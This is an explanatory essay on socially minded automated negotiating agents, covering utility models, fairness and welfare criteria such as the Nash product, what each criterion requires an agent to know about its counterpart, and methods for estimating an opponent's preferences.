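# What socially minded negotiating agents must know about the other side, and when they can count on cooperation

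## Socially minded negotiating agents and the two things they take for granted

In automated negotiation, a computer program, called an agent, bargains on behalf of a person or an organisation, its principal. The other party may be a person or another program. Researchers have worked on such agents since the early 1980s, and some companies now use them for routine business. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes how Walmart uses AI to agree replenishment terms with suppliers of low-margin, frequently bought goods, with no human approving the result. For a week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a marketplace in which its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no employee could step in once bargaining had started.

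Most negotiating agents try to get as much as possible for their own principal. A smaller group also considers what the other side gets, or gives weight to values such as fairness and privacy. These agents depend on knowing what the other side wants and on the other side trying to be considerate too, but their designers have often assumed these conditions without ensuring them.

### How an automated negotiation works

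A negotiation starts from a list of issues that the parties have to settle, such as price, quantity and delivery date. An offer names a value for every issue. Under the usual procedure, called alternating offers, one party makes an offer and the other accepts, makes a counter-offer or walks away. They take turns until someone accepts, someone leaves or the deadline passes. Delay can make a deal worth less even before the deadline. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) uses a discount factor that reduces the value of every deal as the rounds go by. At a factor of 0.5, an agreement worth 0.7 at the start is worth 0.35 in the last round.

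To compare offers an agent needs a number for each one, its utility. Most research in the field uses additive utility, a weighted sum over the issues. Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues (2021), in *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?*, write it as

U(o) = Σ wᵢ · Vᵢ(oᵢ)

where o is the offer, wᵢ is the importance of issue i, and Vᵢ(oᵢ) is a score from 0 to 1 for the value that the offer gives to that issue. The weights add up to 1. A buyer who puts 0.75 on price and 0.25 on delivery, and who scores an offer at 0.6 for price and 1 for delivery, gets 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 from it. The formula is convenient because an outsider has only a few numbers to learn, but it leaves out any interaction between issues. A buyer for whom quick delivery matters only when the order is large does not fit it.

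Each party also has a walk-away value, the utility it gets if there is no deal, and it has no reason to sign anything worth less than that. The following example will serve from here on. A buyer's agent, A, and a supplier's agent, B, can sign one of four contracts, with utilities on a scale up to 100:

| Contract | Worth to A (buyer) | Worth to B (supplier) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 30 |
| Q | 70 | 50 |
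| R | 54 | 60 |
| S | 30 | 80 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Both sides would do better with any of the four contracts than with no deal. All four are also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other contract on the list would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Each step down the table gives A less and B more. A fifth contract worth 50 to A and 40 to B would not be Pareto-optimal, because Q gives both more.

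Real negotiators often stop at contracts like that fifth one. *From Chats to Markets*, a study from February 2026, tested language models on 160 buyer–seller tasks and found that reaching an agreement was easier than reaching an efficient one. The best performer on efficiency, a Claude model, came close to the Pareto-optimal line in only 21.2% of cases, against 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Agreements that were both efficient and reasonably even were rarer still, at 8.5% and 8.1% respectively.

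The table shows both columns of utilities, but preferences are normally private. A knows the issues, the possible values and the deadline, but only its own column, and often it is not certain even of that. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an experiment from October 2026, two users divide books, hats and balls through their agents. One user earns 1 point for a book, 3 for a hat and 1 for a ball, and the other user's values may differ. When the user is present, the agent starts without these figures and has to ask for priorities in ordinary words before it commits to a split.

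Parties have good reason to keep their preferences private. If A learned that B's walk-away value is 0, A could refuse every deal except P, and B would do better to take 30 than to leave with nothing.

### What makes an agent socially minded

Lin and Kraus, in *Automated Negotiations*, distinguish cooperative agents, which try to maximise the parties' joint utility, from non-cooperative agents, which maximise their own regardless of the other side's. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues call an agent social if it aims to optimise both sides' utility functions. Stern and colleagues allow for intermediate cases by letting the user set a weight from 0, where only the agent's own utility counts, to 1, where the agent ranks agreements by the average utility of all parties. Here, an agent is socially minded if the other side's utility affects its ranking of agreements at all.

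The weight can change a great deal. At 0, supplier B's best contract is S, worth 80 to it. At 1, B compares averages, and P comes out ahead of S by 62.5 to 55. B would then offer P and accept 30 in place of 80, because A's gain of 65 is larger than B's loss of 50. (An average is only one way to combine two utilities, and other ways pick other contracts.)

A principal may want an agent that gives things away because the other side's welfare is sometimes the whole point. Stern and colleagues mention a charity that hires people to help them out of poverty, and a firm that has to settle the date and menu of a staff cooking class with representatives of several departments. Other reasons are closer to enlightened self-interest. A worker who has agreed to poor conditions will soon look for another job, so a lopsided contract may not last. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues add that agents may share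 opinions about their counterparts, so a selfish one finds fewer partners later. These self-interested motives give no reason for restraint in a single anonymous deal. The companies that build these systems have not settled the matter either. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party.

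Value-aware agents come from a neighbouring line of research. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes them as agents that explicitly represent human values and can reason with and about those values. Two people may both care about privacy and safety but weigh them differently, and the paper calls each person's weighting a value system.

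Negotiation over such matters is still uncommon. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that automated negotiation deals mainly with prices and resources, and that even work on privacy has tended to treat personal data as something to exchange for money. Their example is an environmental monitoring drone. It must follow aviation rules whatever anyone prefers, but within those rules, collecting better data may disturb wildlife more and leave nearby residents with less privacy, and the people affected can reasonably disagree about the balance. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) starts from an earlier system in which two robots negotiated over their users' ethical preferences to decide which should have priority for a shared elevator.

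An agent can be value-aware without being socially minded, for example if it guards its own user's privacy and ignores everyone else's. Fairness is different, because an agent can't judge whether a deal is fair by looking at only one side.

Both kinds of agent are easy to confuse with an ordinary self-interested agent that makes concessions. Such an agent typically sets a minimum utility it will accept and lowers it as the deadline approaches. Buyer A might insist on P at first, accept Q halfway through and settle for R at the end. A still cares only about its own utility, although its concessions look like growing consideration for supplier B. If B had been willing to sign P in the first round, the self-interested A would have signed, whereas a socially minded A might still have preferred Q, depending on how it combines the two sides' utilities. Concessions alone are therefore poor evidence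 of an agent's aims, and they can put the agent making them at a disadvantage. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues recall that HardHeaded won the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, the field's annual contest, by simply waiting for its opponents to concede.

The two designs also need different information. To close a deal, A has to find out which contracts B will accept, but to act on a social aim, it has to know how good each contract is for B, which is harder to learn. HerbT+, the agent that Stern and colleagues built, estimates how good each contract is for B from which contracts B will accept.

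### Two assumptions that usually arrive together

The first assumption is that the agent knows enough about the other side's preferences. Without the right-hand column of the table, A sees only 95, 70, 54 and 30. However much A is meant to care about the supplier, it cannot tell from those four numbers whether a contract is generous to B or merely bad for A.

The second assumption is shared commitment, meaning that every party pursues a social aim and expects the others to do the same. Stern and colleagues found both assumptions in earlier decentralised designs for maximising social welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities. All the agents in those designs aimed to maximise this sum, and each already had some information about the preferences of at least some of the others.

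Stern and colleagues argue that the two assumptions are linked. If every agent wants the contract with the highest total, B gains nothing by hiding its figures and may as well disclose them, since a bad choice by A would frustrate B's aim as much as A's. A designer who assumes the common aim therefore needs almost no further assumption to conclude that A knows B's figures.

Suppose instead that only some agents in the group are socially minded, and that the agents cannot tell which ones are. An agent that announces its preferences may be a cooperative one telling the truth for the common good, or a selfish one inventing figures to draw the others into a deal that suits it. The fully social supplier, B, offers P because A values P at 95, but a selfish buyer would claim 95 whatever P was really worth to it. If the true figure were 80, the total for P would be 110, below Q's 120, and B would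 have given up 20 of its own points for a contract with a lower total, which is worse even by B's social standard.

An honest agent that suspects it may be dealing with selfish ones also has reason to say less, because, as Stern and colleagues point out, revealing its true preferences gives the other negotiators leverage. In a mixed population, then, some of what an agent hears is false, and a good deal of true information goes unsaid.

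I would put some weight on the word "usually" here, because the link is looser in practice than the argument may suggest.

Agents can share aims and still not know what the people they represent want. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues pointed out in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (2017) that people often cannot state their preferences clearly and tire of being asked, so an agent may have nothing accurate to disclose. The problem persists with much better software. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents chatted with employees for about five minutes each and then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of the books matched its person's own ranking in 61% of pairs, where coin-flipping would give about half. *Project Swap* attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their own people.

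An agent can also know the other side well without sharing an aim with it. A buyer that has dealt with the same supplier for years may know the supplier's costs well, and the supplier may still care only about its own margin.

The argument for free disclosure works when everyone maximises the same thing, but an agent that is only somewhat socially minded maximises something different. If supplier B's weight is one half, its score for a contract is three quarters of its own utility plus one quarter of A's, which gives S 67.5 and P only 46.25. A fully social buyer would choose P, so B still has a motive to make P look worse than it is, even though it cares about the buyer.

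### The benevolent agent

The second assumption is much older than the current interest in social welfare. It goes back to distributed artificial intelligence, the field that began to study how several programs could solve a problem together. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) complained that virtually all researchers in that field gave their agents identical or non-conflicting goals, and they named this the "benevolent agent assumption". Such agents share data and hypotheses and carry out whatever tasks the others request. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein later described the term as a label for the components of earlier systems "that had an assumed common interest".

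They objected that assuming agents will help each other removes most of what is interesting about interaction. Real agents have their own goals and will not necessarily help, yet their conflict is seldom total. For example, autonomous military vehicles from two allied armies would have to cooperate without wanting quite the same things, and even enemy vehicles might both find it useful to avoid a fight for a while. An automated secretary arranging a meeting has to represent its owner's wishes against another secretary's. They also thought that agents with a common goal would still have some conflicts. Robots building a space station together would have minor ones when fuel ran low or objects drifted.

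Rosenschein and Genesereth replaced the assumption of benevolence with a model from game theory. Each agent names an offer group, the set of outcomes it is willing to accept, and the deal is the outcome that appears in every agent's group. If buyer A names P and Q, and supplier B names Q, R and S, the deal is Q. If the groups share several outcomes, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents' promises are binding. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that an agent with rational partners can safely leave out of its group an outcome that is worse for everybody than some other outcome. Agents with no goodwill can therefore cooperate to some extent, provided that somebody enforces their promises.

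The model drops the second assumption and largely keeps the first. Its payoff tables list what each outcome is worth to both players, and in some of the reasoning one player uses these values to work out the other's move. Work on hidden preferences came later. Rosenschein's list of his group's work includes a 1991 paper with Gilad Zlotkin on incomplete information and deception.

The criticism did not end the use of benevolent agents. In 2021, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues noted that the designers of many cooperative negotiation models still assumed the other party would play the same cooperative strategy, or at least a cooperative one. They accept this assumption for some domains, and it seems harmless when one company owns every agent. They reject it for open systems, where agents built by different people come and go, and they designed their social agent without assuming any particular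 behaviour from its opponent.

Anthropic's office marketplace was a small open system of this kind, even though every agent in it was a Claude model. One employee wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler"; another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with low bids. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. This is mildly reassuring, but a friendly market among colleagues provides little evidence about how agents would fare between strangers with more than $100 at stake.

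More recent proposals would have agents exchange commitments to values instead of tables of utilities. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that such a commitment carries more information, because it covers both the outcomes an agent cares about and the norms it will follow in unforeseen situations, and that this could support trust between negotiators. But a selfish agent can lie about its values as easily as about its utilities, and the paper lists how to stop manipulation by agents that "falsely claim principled commitments" as an open question.

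## How the choice of social aim decides what the agent must know

Telling buyer A to care about supplier B does not tell it which contract to propose, even if A can see both columns of the table and B's figures are honest. P gives the two companies the most in total, R gives the most to whichever company does worse, and Q has the largest product of gains. A principal could defend any of these as the considerate choice.

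*Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* urges designers to look beyond the sum of utilities, and points to the long dispute in philosophy and the social sciences between utilitarians, who favour the total, and egalitarians. Researchers who evaluate negotiating agents use several measures at once. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), for example, lists joint utility and two fairness measures, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The choice of measure also determines what A must find out about B, and some of those facts are much harder to get than others.

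### Four aims and their formulas

Write U_A(o) and U_B(o) for what contract o is worth to each party, and d_A and d_B for their walk-away values. The least demanding aim is to reach any Pareto-optimal deal, which all four contracts are. The other three aims each maximise a single number:

| Aim | Number to maximise | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | U_A(o) + U_B(o) | **125** | 120 | 114 | 110 |
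| Largest minimum | min{U_A(o), U_B(o)} | 30 | 50 | **54** | 30 |
| Largest Nash product | (U_A(o) − d_A) × (U_B(o) − d_B) | 2,850 | **3,500** | 3,240 | 2,400 |

The Nash product applies only to contracts that leave neither party below its walk-away value, because two negative gains would multiply to a positive number.

One way to test what an aim requires the agent to know is to change B's numbers without changing B's preferences. If the selected contract changes, the aim depends on more than those preferences.

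### How far rankings go

To check whether a contract is Pareto-optimal, A needs to know only how each party ranks the contracts. B could replace its utilities of 30, 50, 60 and 80 with 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the same contracts would still be Pareto-optimal.

The parties' rankings alone do not determine which of the four contracts to sign. A ranks them P, Q, R, S, and B ranks them in reverse. Swapping the two parties, while also swapping P with S and Q with R, leaves the situation unchanged. A rule that treats the parties alike and ignores the contracts' names therefore gives no reason to choose Q over R. At best, it can rank Q and R as fairer than P and S.

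With a continuous range of possible deals the position is worse. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, reports a result that Lloyd Shapley published in 1969. For two parties, the only rules that depend on nothing but rankings are those that give one party everything and the rule that always ends in no deal. (On a finite list many other such rules exist.)

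Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, ran into the same obstacle earlier. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy five conditions at once, though each looks reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen and others concluded that rankings carry too little information for satisfactory social decisions. Sen also showed, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), that knowing how strongly each person prefers one thing to another does not remove the obstacle if nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information, including such comparisons, the most promising way to overcome it.

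### Comparing one party's utility with the other's

Strength of preference has a fairly exact meaning in this literature. Suppose B is indifferent between signing Q for certain and taking a gamble with a 62.5% chance of S and otherwise no deal. If no deal counts as 0 and S as 80, Q must count as 50. Similar questions can fix the numbers for all of B's options once the zero point and the size of the unit have been chosen, and both choices are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two choices but measure the same temperatures.

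Doubling all of B's numbers makes P, Q, R and S worth 60, 100, 120 and 160 to it. This changes only the unit, not B's preferences or its attitude to gambles. But the sums are now 155, 170, 174 and 190, so the contract with the largest sum is S, B's best, instead of P, its worst. To maximise a sum, A therefore has to know how many points on A's scale one point on B's scale is worth.

A can't learn B's scale by watching B bargain, because a purely self-interested supplier makes and accepts the same offers whether its scale runs to 80 or to 160. A therefore needs another source for the common unit.

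Doubling also moves the largest minimum from R to Q, but for a different reason. This aim depends on comparing levels, such as whether B is worse off than A under a given contract. Adding 30 to all of B's figures, including its walk-away value, leaves the largest sum at P, because every total rises by the same amount. But it moves the largest minimum to Q, because B now appears better off than A in cases where it used to appear worse off.

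An agent seeking the largest minimum, however, does not need to know how strong the parties' preferences are. Taking the square root of every number in both columns preserves each party's ranking and every judgement about which party is worse off, so R still has the largest minimum. But the largest sum moves from P to Q, which now totals 15.4 against P's 15.2.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers made these links exact in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). They considered rules that treat everyone alike, never rank an outcome below one that is worse for somebody and better for nobody, and compare any two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two. If gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not, the only such rule ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities. If only levels are comparable, and people who are indifferent between two outcomes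 do not affect the choice, the rule must give priority to either the worst-off or the best-off, and a mild equity requirement rules out priority to the best-off. Under these conditions, the comparisons available to a designer largely determine the aim.

Designers often rely on a convention to compare the parties' utilities. When both companies care only about profit, euros can serve as a common unit, although a thousand euros may matter far more to a small supplier than to a large retailer. When money isn't involved, designers usually put every party's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, as the additive formula does by making the weights add up to 1. This amounts to assuming that getting their own best result matters equally to all parties.

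The details of the convention can change which contract has the largest sum. If each party's walk-away value counts as 0 and its best contract as 1, P has the largest sum, at 1.375 to Q's 1.362. If each party's worst contract on the list counts as 0 instead, Q's sum is larger, at 1.015 to P's 1. Neither version describes the two companies more accurately than the other.

### What the Nash product avoids, and what it needs instead

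Doubling B's numbers doubles every Nash product, so Q still has the highest one. This is the main advantage of the Nash product for an agent with no common unit it can trust.

John Nash proved in 1950 that his product is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. As Kıbrıs sets them out, the chosen deal must be Pareto-optimal; parties in symmetrical positions must gain equally; changing the zero point or unit of one party's utility scale must not change the deal; and removing deals that were not chosen must not change the choice. The proof assumes the parties can agree on lotteries between deals, which real contracts seldom include.

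The last condition is the disputed one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule drops it and compares each party's gain with the largest gain that party could have hoped for. Under Q, A gets 74% of its best and B gets 62.5%. Every other contract gives at least one party less than 62.5%, so this rule also selects Q. If a regulator bans P, however, Q becomes A's best contract. R then gives A 77% of its best and B 75%, so the rule switches to R, even though neither rule had selected P. The Nash product still selects Q. Someone who thinks that A has lost a legitimate hope will prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky answer. An agent that follows this rule must also know each party's best attainable deal.

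An agent that maximizes the Nash product does need to know strength of preference. Taking the square roots of B's figures alone leaves B's ranking unchanged but moves the largest product from Q to P. The transformed figures describe a more risk-averse party. Kıbrıs notes the general result that, under the Nash rule, a party gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* finds no obvious reason why a fair rule should reward the bolder bargainer.

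The same article disputes the standard claim that the Nash product avoids comparing persons. The product compares how quickly each party's gain grows relative to what that party has already gained, and this comparison decides who gets what, even though it does not compare A's happiness with B's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about social choice as a whole. It finds that the old claim that social choice needs comparisons of welfare between people is false if read narrowly, but that the current state of the field supports a broader reading. The narrow point is still useful to a designer, because A can compute the Nash product without fixing an exchange rate between its points and B's.

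In exchange, A must know the walk-away values. Return to the original scale and suppose another customer has offered B a contract worth 40. B will now refuse P. Its gains from Q, R and S shrink to 10, 20 and 40, the products are 700, 1,080 and 1,200, and the Nash product selects S. Nothing about the four contracts has changed, and A's share has fallen from 70 to 30 because of an offer it may never see. (A false claim about such an offer would move the result just as far.)

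The other aims use walk-away values mainly to exclude deals that somebody would refuse. With P excluded, Q has the largest sum and R still has the largest minimum. A second version of the largest minimum, which Kıbrıs presents as the egalitarian rule, maximises the smaller of the two gains over the walk-away values instead of the smaller utility. With B's walk-away value at 40, it selects S. This version needs a common unit and walk-away values but no comparison of levels, because it measures each party's gain from that party's own walk-away value.

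Whether a socially minded agent should accept those starting points is a moral question. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article borrows an example from Sen in which workers facing unemployment may accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. Under the Nash product, starvation would be the baseline and any wage above it would count as a gain. An agent that wants to avoid exploiting a weak counterpart would have to correct for that baseline. To do so, it needs some idea of how badly off the counterpart is, which is the comparison of levels that the Nash product was meant to avoid.

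In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) present a way to estimate the Nash deal without the whole set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which classical solvers need but real negotiation data do not supply. They trained a generative model, of the type used to produce images, to output a pair of utilities directly, and steered its last steps towards a higher Nash product. On synthetic problems it came within 0.55 percentage points of the true optimum. On two collections of human negotiations, its efficiency was 88.67% (Deal or No Deal) and 54.24% (CaSiNo). The model still takes the parties' walk-away values and priorities as inputs, so the agent avoids a hard calculation but must find out the same things about B.

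### When the other side cares about privacy or safety as such

Under all these aims, a contract's value depends only on the utilities it produces. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article gives a case where utilities seem not to be enough. Two people with identical utility functions are walking on a Greek island when one finds $100. Changing it into euros requires a passport, which only the other has with her. Their utilities depend only on the amounts they receive, not on who found the money, so maximizing the Nash product splits it equally. But both may feel that the finder deserves more.

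Values such as privacy raise a related problem. Suppose buyer A wants live tracking of supplier B's delivery drivers, and B cares about the drivers' privacy for its own sake, not because a leak would cost money. In principle, A can treat tracking as one more issue with a weight, but it is less obvious what A needs to know to do so.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues use the term value inference for identifying people's values and how they prioritise them. Suppose A has done this and knows that B gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.4. If tracking harms privacy and makes driving safer, a simple score for the clause is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so B would rather do without it. A second supplier has the same weights, but its insurer already tracks every van. The clause takes away no more of its privacy and scores +0.4, so this supplier wants the clause even though its values are identical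 to B's.

An agent cannot predict which deals someone will prefer from their values alone. It must also know how each clause would affect each value in the circumstances, and what the person means by that value. Osman (2025) argues in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that these meanings change with time, context and person. Even income inequality has many competing formulas, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Osman's group is asking doctors to mark, case by case, whether an action promotes or harms four principles of medical ethics, and plans to infer formulas from their answers that fit how the doctors understand those principles.

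Robots that negotiate for their users need the same extra facts. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes an airport where two robots are each pushing a passenger's wheelchair. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for a flight that is about to board. When both robots need something only one can use, such as a lift, each consults its user's ethical profile, a set of graded dispositions for different settings. The passengers also supply their status, because conditions such as "elderly" or "injured" determine which dispositions apply. In tests with real robots, pairs reached agreement in more than 73% of scenarios, taking 0.67 seconds on average. The system takes the profiles as given, and a high rate of agreement does not show that users would endorse the outcomes.

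### Negotiating norms from values

A contract can also consist of rules. In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) built an agent that negotiates over norms, which specify who must, must not or may do what, towards whom and under which condition. In their example, a hospital that puts privacy first has to settle with a government agency that prioritises national security who may see patients' records.

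The Nova agent has a weight for each value, with the weights adding up to 1, and a private list of what promotes or harms each value, rather than a ready-made utility function. When it receives an offer, it looks for revisions that improve the offer by its own values. It can change who a norm applies to, change the condition or the permitted action, or turn a permission into a prohibition. A revision's score is the total weight of the values it promotes minus the total weight of those it harms. For instance, if a permission to share records applies to the whole agency, narrowing it to a single officer scores the weight of privacy minus the weight of national security.

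The agent chains such revisions to build a map of possible offers, from the ones it likes least to the ones it likes best. It starts with offers near the top and moves down as the deadline approaches. When several offers are equally good for it, it proposes the one most similar to the other side's last offer.

The agent considers the other side's wishes only in that last step. It never estimates the agency's weights, so it could not compute a sum, a minimum or a Nash product. Nova is value-aware but not socially minded in the sense used here. It needs a shared vocabulary of roles, actions and values, but much less knowledge of its counterpart than any of the social aims requires.

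Aydoğan and colleagues tested it on 16 computer science students, who played the government agency against the Nova agent and against a simpler one that conceded a step at a time. Seven had instructions to hold out for unrestricted access to records, and nine could settle for less. The average welfare of the two sides was 0.50 with Nova in both groups, compared with 0.28 and 0.33 with the simpler agent. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 95% level (p = 0.08 and 0.09), and three students in each group reached no deal with the simpler agent, which lowered its average. The nine students with room to concede rated their agreements with Nova significantly higher, at 7.78 out of 10 compared with 4.56, and found Nova more collaborative.

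The welfare figure compares the two sides by convention. The hospital's half comes from the agent's own map of offers, and the students' half comes from the order of preference in their instructions, each scaled from 0 to 1. Averaging them requires treating ranks as strengths of preference and a step up one scale as worth the same as a step up the other. The students' ratings avoid this problem and are the better evidence. Because the students were following assigned preferences, the experiment could not test whether people's values predict which norms they would want.

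### Preferences that change while the system is running

Autili and colleagues, whose monitoring drone appeared earlier, think designers should specify in advance how the drone gathers and updates people's ethical preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, they call the rules that bind the drone hard ethics and the choices left open within those rules soft ethics. The drone would negotiate only over soft ethics. It would update its picture of people's preferences as it flew, since wildlife may be more sensitive in one season than another and a village may object to cameras during a festival.

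This would add to what an agent must know. People may care about a value only up to a threshold, so a single weight misdescribes their preferences. Some values may also have no common measure, which is why the proposal calls for negotiation over privacy, fairness and sustainability without combining them into one utility function. The difficulty of comparing A with B then also arises among B's own values. If B cannot say whether a little less privacy is worth a little more safety, it cannot rank all the contracts, and even the test for Pareto-optimality gives fewer clear answers.

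Some of those affected will not take part in the negotiation. Residents under the flight path make no offers that the drone could learn from, and wildlife cannot state a preference. Autili and colleagues leave open how to represent such parties without making the process too slow. Their paper is a research agenda and does not present a working system.

An agreement on norms may not stay acceptable. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes refining the norms and also influencing the members' values until the two fit. A negotiating agent that influenced those values would be changing the preferences it was supposed to respect.

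### Aims and the knowledge they require

The table assumes that both parties share an aim. Parties with different ideas of fairness need to know more than it lists. Whatever the aim, an agent must also know enough about walk-away values to avoid proposing a deal that either party will refuse.

| Aim | What the agent must know about both parties | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Any Pareto-optimal deal | Rankings of the possible deals | Strength of preference; any comparison between the parties |
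| Largest sum | Strength of preference; a common unit | Comparable levels |
| Largest minimum utility | Rankings; comparable levels, to tell who is worse off under each deal | Strength of preference |
| Largest minimum gain | Size of each gain over the walk-away value, in a common unit | Comparable levels |
| Largest Nash product | Strength of preference; exact walk-away values | A common unit; comparable levels |
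| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Strength of preference; exact walk-away values; each party's best attainable deal | A common unit; comparable levels |
| Any of these, when a party holds values such as privacy | In addition: what the party means by each value, its priorities and thresholds, and what each clause does to each value in the circumstances | |

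## Estimating the other side's preferences from its offers and words

Nearly every entry in that table includes something about B that only B knows. If B does not volunteer it, A has to infer it from B's offers, the remarks that come with them, and B's answers to A's offers. A uses these to build a counterpart model, a working estimate of B's preferences. The model usually takes the additive form, so A has to estimate B's weights and scores.

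A negotiation gives an agent little evidence about B's preferences. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, report that a negotiation typically lasts 5 to 30 moves and that a single offer gives little information. Every method therefore adds an assumption about how B bargains, and goes wrong when B bargains differently. None of the methods can supply the missing common unit, so they fix B's scale by convention.

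### Counting what recurs

The simplest assumption is that B asks most often for what it likes best. Suppose that 7 of B's first 10 offers specify delivery in 30 days and the other 3 specify 10 days. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues estimate B's score for value j of issue i as

V̂ᵢ(j) = (1 + nⱼ)^γ / maxₖ (1 + nₖ)^γ

where nⱼ is the number of offers that contain the value, and the bottom line is the same expression for the value B has offered most. Set γ to 1 for now. The counts of 7 and 3 become 8 and 4, so 30 days scores 1 and 10 days scores 4/8 = 0.5. Adding one to every count, known as add-one or Laplace smoothing, means that a value B has not offered yet does not score zero. Delivery in 20 days, which B has never mentioned, gets 1/8.

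Estimating the issues' weights requires a second assumption, that B holds firm on what matters most and gives way elsewhere. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues' agent divides B's offers into successive blocks of equal length and compares each block with the one before. For each issue, it uses a chi-squared test (a standard check on whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance) to judge whether the mix of values has changed. If an issue's mix has shifted towards values that B seems to like less, the agent concludes that B has made a concession and adds weight to every issue whose mix stayed the same. For example, if B starts to offer quicker delivery but keeps its price the same, price gains weight. The additions shrink as the deadline approaches, because B may then have to give way on important issues too.

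One way to estimate an opponent's preferences is to assume that it most values the issues on which its offers vary least. Stern and colleagues describe a 2018 agent that did the opposite and treated the issues on which offers varied most as the most valuable. Both readings are guesses about the opponent's tactics, and the offers alone are not enough to tell which is right.

Counting also measures the strength of a preference poorly. The score of 0.5 for quicker delivery comes from how often B offered it. B's true scores might be 1 and 0.9, but B may keep offering its first choice until somebody presses it to change. The order of the values may still be correct, but an agent that maximises a sum or a Nash product also needs their sizes.

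Repeated offers distort the estimate most. Suppose B makes the same offer ten times. The delivery time in that offer scores 1, and every other delivery time scores 1/11, or about 0.09. After a hundred repetitions, the others score about 0.01, even though A has learned nothing since the first offer. An exponent γ below 1 reduces the effect. At γ = 0.5, the two lower scores become 0.30 and 0.10. The issue weights don't change, because B has conceded nothing. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues' agent therefore waits until it has received a set share of all possible offers before it relies on the model to look for the largest Nash product.

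Counting is still used because it takes little computation and needs no training data. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that keeps a count-based estimate of its opponent's preferences and updates it with every offer. The agent came second among dozens on individual utility in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, with an average of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner.

ChargingBoul has no social aim and uses its estimate of the other side's preferences defensively. Near the end of a negotiation with an opponent that concedes late, it proposes the best offer it has received so far if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. A socially minded agent would want the offer to be worth a lot to the opponent, and could use the same model to estimate that value.

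ChargingBoul also estimates how its opponent bargains, which counting values doesn't reveal. After each negotiation, it splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers, it splits that half and repeats the test. An opponent that passes five or more times must have saved its new offers for the end, and ChargingBoul classes it as "Boulware", the usual name for a bidder that concedes late. It sorts the remaining opponents into hardliners and conceders with a similar test on the utility of their offers. ChargingBoul then adjusts its own bidding for the next negotiation with the same opponent, for instance by conceding just as late.

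We can learn little from the competition results about how much the count contributed to ChargingBoul's performance, and they seem to be better evidence for patient bidding. ChargingBoul came first with 0.742 in an unofficial rerun, after another team had repaired a faulty agent, and it stayed first in a version without the agents' learning mechanisms. It came only tenth, with 0.62, when the developers of a later agent tested theirs against a selection of strong competitors.

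### Weighing candidate profiles

A Bayesian model starts from a list of preference profiles that B might have and gives each a probability. After each offer from B, the model raises the probability of the profiles that make that offer likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Hindriks and Tykhonov keep the list manageable by restricting what a profile can look like. They consider every possible ranking of the issues and convert each ranking into weights by a fixed rule. With three issues, the weights are always 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and only their order is unknown. Across the values of each issue, they allow utility to rise steadily, fall steadily, or peak somewhere in between. The list contains every combination of rankings and shapes, so three issues with five possible shapes each already give 6 × 125 = 750 profiles. Ten issues have more than 3.6 million rankings even before counting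 shapes, so larger negotiations need an approximation.

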